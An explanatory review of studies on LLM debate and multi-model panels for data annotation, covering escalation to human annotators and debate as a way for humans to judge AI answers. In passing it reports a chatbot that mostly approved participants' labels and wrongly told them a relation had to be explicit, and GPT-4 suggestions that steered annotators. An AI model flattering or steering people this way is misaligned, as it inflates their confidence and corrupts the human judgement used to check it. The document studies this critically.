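If one model never changes its label and the others do, most discussions will end with that model's label. Claude was also the most accurate model on average, so some of the improvement over the vote may have come from the others deferring to it. A vote that gave Claude more weight could have had a similar effect without any discussion. The models agreed almost perfectly by the final round, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, but this is not evidence that they chose their labels for the same reasons as the experts.

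*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on six datasets. The panels did slightly better than the average single model, but worse than the best one, which was usually GPT-4o. The weak point here was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to abandon its own correct labels for those of the other models, especially on monetary policy and research abstracts. On a set of doctors' notes, where the task was to relate each part of the treatment plan to the assessment of the patient, discussion sometimes made the labels worse. Tseng and colleagues recommend a panel mainly when it is unclear in advance which model will do best.

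### Debating one category at a time, with confidence scores

People in a discussion usually show how sure they are of each point. Mao, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to give models a similar signal for tasks in which several labels can apply to the same text. An annotator might be certain that a forum post mentions a job loss but unsure whether it mentions a divorce, and a single confidence score for the whole answer would hide that difference.

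The system uses one Qwen model and one Mistral model. The project's ethical approval ruled out commercial models because the posts are sensitive.

1. Each model reads the post and a few worked examples, then reasons about each category separately before deciding which labels apply.
2. Each category gets its own confidence score.
3. The models exchange their reasoning and scores, and each may revise its decisions.
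4. If they still disagree about a label, the tie is broken at random or by a larger model acting as judge.

Mao and colleagues tried three sources for the scores. The first is the model's own stated confidence, the second is how consistent its answers are when it answers several times, and the third is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words.

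The three tasks with expert labels covered life events, symptoms of poor mental health, and risky behaviour in "sharenting" (parents posting about their children online). The table gives macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each label, it balances the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct against the share of true cases the model finds. It then averages the scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A judge broke ties in all the two-model rows.

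| | Life events | Symptoms | Risky behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-model method for each task | 0.737 | 0.687 | 0.814 |
| Two models without debate | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.811 |
| Debate without confidence scores | 0.730 | 0.661 | 0.812 |
| Debate with one entropy score per answer | 0.733 | 0.660 | 0.809 |
| Debate with an entropy score per category | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.807 |

Debate without confidence scores barely differed from no debate on two of the tasks and was worse on symptoms. Entropy scores for each category helped only with life events. The version that scored confidence by repeated answers was more consistent across the tasks, and it significantly outperformed ordinary debate and an earlier confidence-based method in 10 of 12 comparisons. Debate with category scores did better than the best single-model method on life events and symptoms, but not significantly, and was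 about level with it on risky behaviour.

The two models disagreed about at least one label in 26% of the posts on average. Mao and colleagues tracked these disputed decisions in the repeated-answer version. Since a label either applies or doesn't, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so half of the disputed decisions were correct before the debate. For life events, debate changed 20.4% of them from wrong to right and 15.4% from right to wrong, which left 55% correct. After debate, about 53% were correct for symptoms and 54% for risky behaviour. The models therefore settled their disagreements correctly only a little more often than chance.

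Confidence influenced the models, but it was an unreliable guide. When a model abandoned a correct decision, the other model had been more confident in 58% of cases for life events, 62% for risky behaviour and 47% for symptoms. Stated confidence was the least useful source because it varied too little between categories to help the other model decide in which categories to yield.

The number of tokens used depended on the source of the scores. The strongest single-model method was a vote over five answers from one model. Debate with entropy-based scores used about 0.56 times as many tokens as this vote, and debate with scores from repeated answers used about 1.5 times as many.

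An imperfect simulation may still be good enough for some purposes. Mao and colleagues also gave the labels to another model, which predicted a well-being score for each post's author. Its mean squared error was 4.17 without labels, 3.38 with human symptom labels, 3.48 with labels from debate, and 3.52 with labels from a vote over one model's answers. In this case, model-made labels kept most of the benefit of human labels, but debate improved only slightly on the vote.

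### Recreating the discussions of two experts

These experiments compared the models' labels with the final human labels, but not with the disagreements people had settled to reach them. For *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had records of both the final labels and the disagreements. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences had labelled what tutors said in online lessons, choosing from 29 tutoring moves or "none". Some of the moves are similar. For example, telling a pupil to look at the minus sign again could be a hint or a prompt to correct a mistake. Each week, the experts labelled new utterances separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. In an early set of 825 utterances, their first labels had differed on 336, or 41%.

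He and colleagues recreated each of these 336 disputes with two GPT-4o agents. Each agent started with the label that one of the experts had first chosen, and the two then debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' final label in 52.1% of cases. This figure counts the 38 debates that ended without agreement as wrong. In the others, the agents matched the experts 59% of the time.

In a second version, each agent also had a persona drawn from the doctoral thesis of the expert it represented. The match fell to 47.6%, with 36 debates unresolved. The difference is only 15 utterances, so it is weak evidence that personas made the match worse, but they clearly didn't help.

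If the experts always settled on one of their two first labels, choosing between these at random would match their decision half the time. Random choice would do worse if they sometimes agreed on a third label, so the agents may have been somewhat better than chance. Even so, a debate that starts with the experts' original pair of opinions and can last ten rounds seems to reveal little about which opinion prevailed among the experts.

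The agents had the experts' first labels, which a project that wants to replace its experts would not have. He and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o label all 825 utterances twice, once with each expert's persona. The two sets of labels matched the experts' final labels 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. The two sets differed on 110 utterances, which the agents then debated. They settled 100 of these, but only 21.8% of the 110 ended with the experts' label.

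After the debates, the combined labels were right 41.3% of the time, as often as the better persona had been on its own. The percentages imply that, before the debates, one persona had been right on 15 of the 110 disputed utterances, the other on 24, and neither on the remaining 71. They also imply that the debates produced 24 right labels, so always accepting the second persona's choice would have worked equally well.

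GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might debate better, but the labelling task remains hard for newer models. On a later set of 4,032 utterances, the combined labels of six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' labels only 53.4% of the time with the same early guidelines.

### What the experts may have had that the agents lacked

He and colleagues did not test why the simulated discussions went differently, so this explanation is an interpretation. The most obvious gap is that the agents had the experts' labels but not their reasons. An agent that starts with "giving a hint" has to invent an argument for it, which may differ from the expert's. If one expert had noticed, for instance, that the pupil was already correcting the mistake, pointing this out could have quickly ended the real discussion.

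The experts also met every week for months, and each decision could serve as a precedent for later ones. After a discussion, they revised the guidelines to clarify the distinction at issue. When they could not agree, they set the utterance aside and returned to it after the guidelines had developed further, sometimes together with the researchers. Some of the final labels therefore depend on decisions about other utterances, and a debate about one utterance at a time cannot recover those decisions.

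Some outcomes may have had little to do with arguments. One expert may have given in because the distinction seemed unimportant, or because the other had more experience with the age group. When two labels are about equally defensible, the choice may be a convention, which a model can't deduce by arguing well.

Another result from the same project supports the idea that the experts' own decisions were what was missing. When a model rewrote the early guidelines using only the disagreements among other models, accuracy on the later utterances stayed about the same, at 53.1%. It rose to 64.9% when the model instead used the experts' labels and written reasons for 120 disputed utterances.

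### Personas as a source of disagreement

A simulated discussion has to start from a disagreement, and personas are a popular way to create one. The two real experts disagreed on 336 of the 825 utterances, but the simulated experts, with personas based on their theses, disagreed on only 110, so most of the disagreement was lost before any debate began.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, labels depended more on the model than on its persona. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the same utterances with the first expert's persona, with the second expert's, and with none. Cohen's kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between labels from the same model with different personas or none, but only about 0.48 to 0.64 between labels from different models with the same persona.

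A thesis may be a poor source for a persona meant to reproduce an expert's labels. It shows what someone has studied and how they write, but it may not show how they would distinguish a hint from a correction. A persona built from the expert's past labels might capture more of this. The result is consistent with the gains from personas in ChatEval and D3, because those systems used personas to make a panel more accurate, whereas here the personas had to make a model label like a particular person.

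Using different models creates more disagreement, which tends to occur where human annotators also disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared model labels with human labels in 14 studies. Models disagreed with one another far more on the texts that divided human annotators, and their agreement with people fell sharply on the same texts. A mixed panel may therefore help choose cases for human review by finding many of the items that people would need to discuss. But this doesn't make each model a stand-in for a particular expert. Two models may disagree about an utterance for different reasons than the experts did, in which case they would be discussing a different question.

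### Independent annotators and a verifier

Human annotation projects do not always settle disputed items by discussion. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators label a pilot sample of about 50 items per dataset for the ANT-A benchmark and ask about unclear rules. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines. In the main labelling that followed, five of the ten labelled each item without seeing one another's choices.

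The benchmark has seven datasets of 1,500 items each, covering medical texts, payment records, social media and images. Each item has five labels, which preserve disagreements that remained after the guidelines were clarified. For a payment to a business called Leisure Tea House, three annotators chose food and dining because the business sells drinks, and two chose culture and leisure because the guidelines put bars and card rooms there.

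Ke and colleagues compared four ways of organising models on three of the text tasks. The tasks are to find medical terms in a text, judge whether a text raises a privacy concern about a disease, and sort payment records into 31 categories. A label counts as correct if at least two of the five people chose it, so both answers for the tea house would count. The debate followed the design of Du and colleagues.

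| | Medical terms | Disease privacy | Payment records | Cost relative to a single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | 24.3% | 92.4% | 83.3% | 1 |
| Debate | 16.7% | 86.5% | 76.1% | 10.1 |
| Planner and workers | 23.2% | 88.3% | 82.9% | 4.7 |
| Annotators and a verifier | 25.1% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 3.4 |

Debate scored about six to eight points lower than a single model on every task and cost ten times as much. With 1,000 test items per task, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The lenient scoring makes the result stronger evidence against debate, because a debate that ended with a defensible minority view would often still have counted as correct.

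Ke and colleagues give three reasons. The discussions drifted from the guidelines into side arguments, which amplified early mistakes instead of correcting them. The agents had no separate roles, so they moved towards consensus whether or not it was right. The computation required also grew with roughly the square of the number of rounds, because each round added to the text every agent had to read. The first two reasons are plausible, but the comparison does not test them separately.

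Differences in design may explain why Tseng and colleagues found gains instead. Their panels combined different models and discussed an item only if the first labels differed, so discussion could not replace a correct unanimous label with a wrong one. Their tasks and datasets also differed, so it isn't possible to tell how much each of these choices mattered.

The planner in the table divides the work among other agents, so each has only part of the guidelines. Ke and colleagues prefer the arrangement in the last row, in which three annotators label the item separately and write down their reasons. A verifier then compares the reasons with the guidelines and chooses the final label. Nobody has to persuade anyone, and one annotator's mistake can't spread to the other two.

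However, the benefit over a single annotator was only 0.4 to 1.3 points, for more than three times the cost. Ke and colleagues also did not compare the verifier with a simple vote among the three annotators. The annotators were copies of one model that started with the same prompt and had little randomness in their answers, so they probably agreed on many items and left the verifier nothing to decide.

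Learning from human labels made a much larger difference. Ke and colleagues' full system, ANT-OR, practises on 200 labelled items from each task. When it makes a mistake, a model compares the item with two similar ones that the system got right, and writes a rule that separates them. In one case, a payment to a convenience store was titled "Personal Transfer Receipt". All five people filed it under daily necessities, but the word "transfer" misled the untrained system. After practice, the system had a rule giving priority to a clear industry name in the merchant's title. Human annotators work out similar rules in a pilot round.

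Across all seven datasets, practice raised the verifier arrangement's average accuracy from 65.4% to 74.7%. Individual human annotators reached 88.9% on a similar measure, the share of their annotations that at least one of the other four people agreed with. Nearly half of the remaining gap comes from the search for medical terms, where ANT-OR scored 35.9% and people scored 82.8%.

Ke and colleagues also report that adding ANT-OR to the five people as a sixth annotator left their average agreement within two points of the human level. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because 10 of the 15 pairs among six annotators are still pairs of people, which limits how much even a poor model can lower the average. The measure also treats the whole system as one annotator with one label, so in the tea house example the system can give the label chosen by the three people or by the two, but it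 can't reproduce the split between them.

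## Using debate to choose cases for human annotators and to inform them

A panel of models that settles disputes differently from people may still be useful if its disputes show which items need a human annotator. But a debate can select the right items without producing a transcript that helps the annotator, for example if two models disagree on exactly the difficult items but for confused reasons. The models might also argue clearly but agree on a wrong label, in which case the item isn't escalated and no annotator reads their arguments.

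*Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScaleEval, an early system that called on people in this way, to check model judges. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each compare two chatbot answers, then read one another's reasons and judge again. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads their reports and decides. Averaged over 12 sets of comparisons covering brainstorming, coding, mathematics and writing, ScaleEval matched human experts' verdicts 76% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo alone matched them 65% of the time. But the paper does not report how often a person made the decision, so some of the improvement may be due to one human agreeing with others.

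### How DREAM handles one passage

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) report how often their system, DREAM, calls on people, and they test whether the debate helps those people. DREAM fills gaps in the collections that researchers use to test search engines. Such a collection lists the passages that answer each query, but annotators have checked only a small share of them, so a search engine gets no credit for finding a good unchecked passage. DREAM decides whether a passage supports at least one accepted answer to the query.

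Suppose the query is how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the accepted answer is "four to six days". The passage is a forum post by someone who cooked rice on Sunday, finished it on Thursday and felt fine.

1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B receive the query, the answer, the passage and eight guidelines. The prompt assigns agent A the opening position that the passage fully supports the answer, and agent B the opposite position.
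2. Each agent reads both positions, quotes any sentence that supports its reasoning, responds to the other agent and gives a new yes or no. Agent A might argue that Sunday to Thursday is four days. Agent B might cite the guideline that a specific example cannot justify a general statement.
3. If the two answers now match, DREAM accepts that label and the debate ends. If agent A concedes the point, the passage counts as irrelevant.
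4. If the answers differ, each agent reads the arguments from the first round and decides again.
5. If they still differ after the second round, three crowdworkers receive the item together with the agents' latest arguments, and the majority decides.

DREAM's agents start on opposing sides, as in an adversarial debate, but they can switch, and one usually does so immediately. When Ban and colleagues applied DREAM to 116,622 passages, the agents agreed on about 90% after one round and on another 7% after two. The remaining 4,056 passages (3.5%) went to crowdworkers, at a cost of about $506. The opening positions had little lasting influence, since reversing them in a smaller test changed only 22 of 676 labels.

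### How well disagreement selects the cases

The smaller test used 700 items, of which experts had labelled 212 relevant and 488 irrelevant. Ban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of relevant passages labelled correctly and the share of irrelevant passages labelled correctly. This prevents the larger group from dominating the result. The table's figures for model-based methods cover only the items that each method labelled itself.

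| Method | Escalated | Relevant passages correct | Irrelevant passages correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 97.5% | 50.2% | 73.9% |
| LARA | 3.5% | 89.6% | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| LARA | 25.0% | 95.3% | 80.2% | 87.8% |
| LARA | 50.0% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 96.3% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 98.4% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Crowdworkers only | 100% | 97.8% | 89.9% | 93.8% |

LARA converts the probability that a model assigns to its answer into a probability that the passage is relevant, and escalates the least certain cases to people. It learns the conversion from the labels that people provide along the way. At the same escalation rate, DREAM was 13 points more accurate, and LARA had to escalate about half the items to reach similar accuracy.

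Ban and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a better signal than confidence, but their comparison also changed the prompts. DREAM's agents follow the eight guidelines, explain their reasoning and look for supporting sentences. The single judge gets no such guidelines and must answer true or false without an explanation, and LARA also used a simple yes-or-no prompt. The single judge accepted half of the irrelevant passages, a kind of mistake that DREAM's guideline against judging by surface similarity should prevent. LARA was at a further disadvantage when only 3.5% of items were escalated to humans, because it had only about 25 human labels to learn from. A fairer test would give a single judge the same guidelines and let it reason, then escalate the 3.5% of items on which it was least confident.

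Having crowdworkers instead of another copy of Llama decide the escalated cases raised balanced accuracy over all 700 items from 93.3% to 95.1%. The figures for the two groups of passages imply that the crowdworkers got about a dozen more of the roughly 25 escalated cases right than Llama did.

### False consensus

Agents reach a false consensus when they agree on a wrong label. Under DREAM's rule, these errors never reach a person, so even perfect human decisions on the escalated items would not correct them. The shares in the table imply that DREAM accepted about 40 wrong labels in the 700-item test and escalated only about 25 items.

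Nearly all of them were irrelevant passages that the agents accepted as relevant. The true number may be higher. By a separate count, the agents agreed that 269 passages were relevant, but the experts found only 212 relevant passages in the whole sample, so at least 57 of those labels must be wrong. In the large application, DREAM labeled 29,824 passages as relevant that the original collections had missed. If it accepted irrelevant passages there at the rate in the table, roughly 6,500 of those labels are wrong.

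More debate does not reliably remove false consensus. Ban and colleagues had agents continue debating 651 items they had agreed on after the first round, for up to five rounds in total. The share of items with a wrong agreed label fell from 5.0% to 3.9% in the second round, a difference of about eight items, but returned to 5.0% in the third and was 5.1% in the fifth. The second round corrected some easy mistakes, but further debate increasingly led the agents to reject ambiguous passages that were relevant. Two copies of one model may also share a misreading that neither will challenge.

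A larger panel leaves fewer errors undetected but escalates more items. With two Llama and two Qwen models, the agents correctly rejected 97.3% of irrelevant passages, up from 91.9% with the smaller panel, but recognised only 92.0% of relevant ones, down from 98.4%. They also escalated 13.0% of items. Four copies of Llama gave similar results, so much of the effect probably comes from requiring four agents to agree rather than from mixing models. Ban and colleagues judge the larger panels worse because balanced accuracy fell slightly. However, irrelevant passages are more than twice as common as relevant ones in this sample, so the number of accepted wrong labels would fall from about 40 to fewer than 30.

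A project can require confidence as well as agreement. Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, had three models from different companies label Korean sentences about firms' environmental, social and governance records. The models did not discuss the sentences at this stage. Each model alone matched expert labels about 80% of the time. When all three agreed, their label matched the experts' 87.1% of the time. Also requiring a stated confidence of at least 90% raised this to 95.3%.

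The stricter rule leaves far more work for people. In the system's first step, which decides whether a sentence concerns any of these topics, it accepted only 32.9% of sentences, compared with 84.0% when the confidence threshold was 70%. Lee and Kim also tried settling the uncertain sentences by debate, in which the three models defended their labels and a stronger model judged. The resulting labels matched the experts' better than a majority vote did at every threshold, but the improvement may come entirely from the stronger judge rather than the arguments.

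None of these rules measures how many of a project's accepted labels are wrong. To find out, people have to label a random sample of the items on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' label. If 5% of the accepted labels are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten mistakes, which is enough for a rough estimate and for noticing whether they tend to go in the same direction.

### Finding the items that divide people

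On subjective tasks, the cases that need several human annotators are those on which people would disagree, whether or not the models would make a mistake. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, took 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each annotator's label and tested how well models could identify the quarter on which human ratings varied most. Five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, decided separately whether to keep or remove each item.

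The split in the models' votes predicted modestly well which items were in that quarter. Given one item from that quarter and one from the rest, it ranked the more contested item higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61% for a single model's stated confidence. Wawer and Chudziak raised the figure to 72% by also measuring how similar the models' written reasons were.

The study focuses especially on items where the models give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. For example, all five models might recognise that a joke mocks a religion but disagree about whether that justifies removing it. More information about the joke would not settle this disagreement, so the item is a good candidate for human judgement. When the reasons also differ, the models may have understood the joke differently. However, similar wording is only a rough sign of similar reasoning,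 and the study does not establish why the human annotators disagreed.

Wawer and Chudziak also warn that a lack of disagreement can be a failure, because models often agree too early. Recording the votes from before a discussion therefore also helps in deciding which items to send to a person, since the final votes of a debate that ends in consensus no longer show the initial disagreement.

### Whether DREAM's debates helped the people who read them

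Ban and colleagues compared crowdworkers' labels for escalated cases with and without the agents' arguments. Three people labelled each case, and the majority decided. With the arguments, agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.62, and balanced accuracy rose from 87.3% to 92.0%. Accuracy improved by four to five points on both relevant and irrelevant passages, so the arguments did not merely push people towards one label.

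The paper does not give the number of cases in this comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain could be due to chance. Without the arguments, the workers labelled 84.9% of the irrelevant passages correctly, a percentage that requires at least 53 passages. The 700-item test escalated only about 25 cases, so the comparison probably included others, perhaps some of the 4,056 from the large application, where kappa was also 0.62.

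The experts who made the reference labels had also read arguments for and against each passage, written by a smaller Llama model. Crowdworkers who read Llama's arguments may have agreed more with the experts partly because both groups had received similar help. Experts who labeled the passages without reading any model's arguments would provide a better reference.

The rise in kappa is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy, because three people who read the same text may agree more even if the text is misleading. The comparison also had no group that read a single model's explanation, so it does not show whether the workers benefited from seeing two sides or from having any analysis. Experiments in which people judge adversarial debates address that question more directly.

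### A company's account of its own system

Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers, described in 2025 how it uses debate to check human experts' solutions to difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. Two models first solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they debate, and a third model decides whether the expert's answer is correct.

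On Scale's most advanced dataset, a single model caught 23% of the wrong answers, while the debate system caught 82%. But the debate system also flagged correct answers as wrong more often, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. Scale considers this worthwhile because its priority is to keep errors out of the data it sells.

The trade looks less favourable when most answers are correct. Half of the answers in Scale's tests were wrong, whereas in production the final human reviewer had been flagging about 9%. Among 1,000 answers with 90 errors, raising the share of errors caught from 23% to 82% would catch 53 more errors, but a 29-point rise in the false-alarm rate would flag another 264 correct answers. Someone would have to examine about five more false alarms for each additional error caught. This calculation is rough because the rates come from different tests, but it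 shows why the share of errors caught is not enough to judge such a filter, since a system can raise that share by flagging more answers of every kind.

Scale reports that the share of items that the final reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1% after it added the system to its production process. It doesn't describe a comparison group for this figure either, so other changes in the process could have contributed.

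The company also used the debates to give contributors live feedback while they worked. Instead of the debate itself, contributors saw another model's summary of possible mistakes and its suggestions for how to proceed, which did not give the correct answer. Of the contributors, 15% engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of those (about 13% of all contributors) changed a wrong answer to the right one.

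Scale describes no control group, so these figures do not show how much the feedback improved the answers. The people who engaged may already have doubted their solution, and some would probably have found the mistake on a second look. Scale could randomly assign contributors with flagged answers to receive no message, a request to check their work, or the feedback from the debate. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of a warning, and comparing the last two would show what the debate's content adds. The experiment should also count the people who abandon a correct answer, which is a risk because the system raises so many false alarms.

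Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, built two debate tools that they expected to give more useful comments than a single response from a frontier model. In a preregistered experiment, researchers ranked reports on their own economics meta-analyses, 44 in all, without knowing which system had written each report. On average, they ranked the single response 0.66 and 0.57 points better than the two debate tools, although one of the tools had used about thirty times as many tokens. When Gemini ranked the reports, it put that tool first. The experiment tested feedback on finished papers rather than annotation, and the researchers rated usefulness, so it doesn't show whether their papers improved. Still, the results are a good reason to test with annotators themselves whether a debate helps them.

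### When help steers the annotator

Help from a model can also lead annotators to adopt the model's judgement in place of their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, choosing any of 20 themes that applied. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

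The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators choosing the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Most majority votes rejected GPT-4's labels when the annotators worked without help, but most accepted them when the suggestions were on the screen. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without help. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

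The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Annotators without help found four quotes in which people based their decision about vaccination on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model appeared far better only because its suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

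These themes have no independently correct answers, so the suggestions may have improved some labels. But the experiment shows that higher agreement among annotators who see the same suggestion is not a sign of better labels. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that offering alternatives instead of a single set of labels might reduce the effect.

A model can also help annotators without proposing a label. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, built a chatbot on Claude 3 Haiku that questions annotators about their choices. Each of 133 participants labelled two items, discussed each with the chatbot, and could then change the labels. One item was a product review that might be sarcastic. The other asked whether a sentence expressed a relation, for instance whether a sentence about Alexander Litvinenko dying at "his home in London" implies that he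 lived there. The researchers instructed the chatbot to ask for evidence, point out inconsistencies and stay neutral.

Participants changed 24% of their labels on the relation task and 6% on sarcasm. Of the 71 relation labels with a known right answer, 38 (54%) were correct before the discussion and 46 (65%) after it. Khadar and colleagues compared this with a 2018 study in which crowdworkers discussed the same items with each other, and accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. The two studies used different participants, years apart, and Khadar and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its labels without the chatbot.

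The eight additional correct labels may also partly reflect a push towards the more common answer rather than better reasoning. The chatbot sometimes told participants, wrongly, that the sentence had to state the relation explicitly. This would encourage them to choose "not expressed", and most of the changes on the relation task went in that direction. "Not expressed" was the right answer for 45 of the 71 labels, so choosing it every time would have given 63% accuracy, close to the 65% that participants reached after the discussion.

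Confidence rose more than accuracy. Across both tasks, participants were very sure of 58% of their labels before the discussion and 85% afterwards. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one participant compared the conversation to an echo chamber. In another conversation, the chatbot called one label more accurate, despite its instructions. Labelling and discussing the two items took about 15 minutes, so this kind of help is probably practical only for the few items that a project escalates.

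Neither experiment tested a two-sided debate. Annotators in the first saw one model's labels without arguments for or against them, and those in the second answered questions about their own view. Two opposing arguments might steer annotators less, because they give a reason for each label, but annotators could still all follow the better-written side. Asking for a label before showing the arguments, as Khadar and colleagues did, at least preserves the annotator's first judgement and shows how often and in which direction the debate changes it.

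## Whether reading an AI debate improves people's judgements

Researchers have tested adversarial debate with human judges mostly on questions with known answers. Reading a debate made people about 7 points more accurate in a study of claims about COVID-19. In a study of new technologies, the gain was about 10 points across everyone who read a debate. Debate also misled fewer people than a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Annotators would rarely have such a bad adviser, so it is unclear whether a debate would help them more than reading a few relevant passages or the model's own answer.

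### Short debates and hidden texts

The first experiments used debates written by people. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Experienced writers argued for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one and supported their arguments with short passages from the story. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some also saw the passages, and others saw the passages and the arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the passages but not the arguments, and least accurate when they had only the story. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

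The writers in that experiment had not responded to each other, which might have made it hard to tell good arguments from bad ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each side and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. The arguments also had no effect when the payment rules encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

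*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued alone (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and it was less convincing than people when arguing alone for the wrong answer. Judges still chose correctly 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person.

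The study also scored the judges' stated probabilities. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of p and continued for t extra rounds scored

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, even though they were right at least 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall below −1. Without it, these judges would still have scored only about as well as someone who always said 50%, because a few confident mistakes cancelled out many correct answers. For example, a judge who gives the right answer a probability of 5% loses 4.3 points.

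A year later, AI debaters were good enough to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story. They were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Khan and colleagues expect people who can read the whole story to reach at least 89%. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy, so a project could generate each debate once and show the same transcript to several annotators.

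The hidden story probably explains much of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. A judge who has never seen the story has little other evidence, so any genuine quotation is useful. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, even consultancy raised accuracy by 18 points, although the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and adding an opposing debater raised it by another 10. The judges in the 2022 studies could look at the story themselves, and the selected passages already pointed them to the evidence, so the arguments had less to add. The later studies also used longer exchanges and, in one case, much more practised debaters, which may explain some of the difference.

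Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it the debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right.

Annotators usually have the item in front of them. A rater comparing the two necklace answers, for example, can read both in full, so debaters can only suggest how to weigh what the rater has already read. A rater who has to judge a 50-page report without time to read all of it is more like a judge who can't see the story. Debaters could help that rater by quoting the decisive pages, provided that software checks the quotations.

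### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. The judges in the hidden-text experiments had no strong opinions about the stories. For the COVID-19 study, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. These judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The correct answers came from a dataset whose makers had checked the claims against journal articles.

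Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions in each round. The models could cite web pages, including ones containing misinformation. After the three rounds, the judge answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
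|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 10 points. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points), where it was not significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues describe debate as most helpful to mainstream judges, but a test of whether its advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

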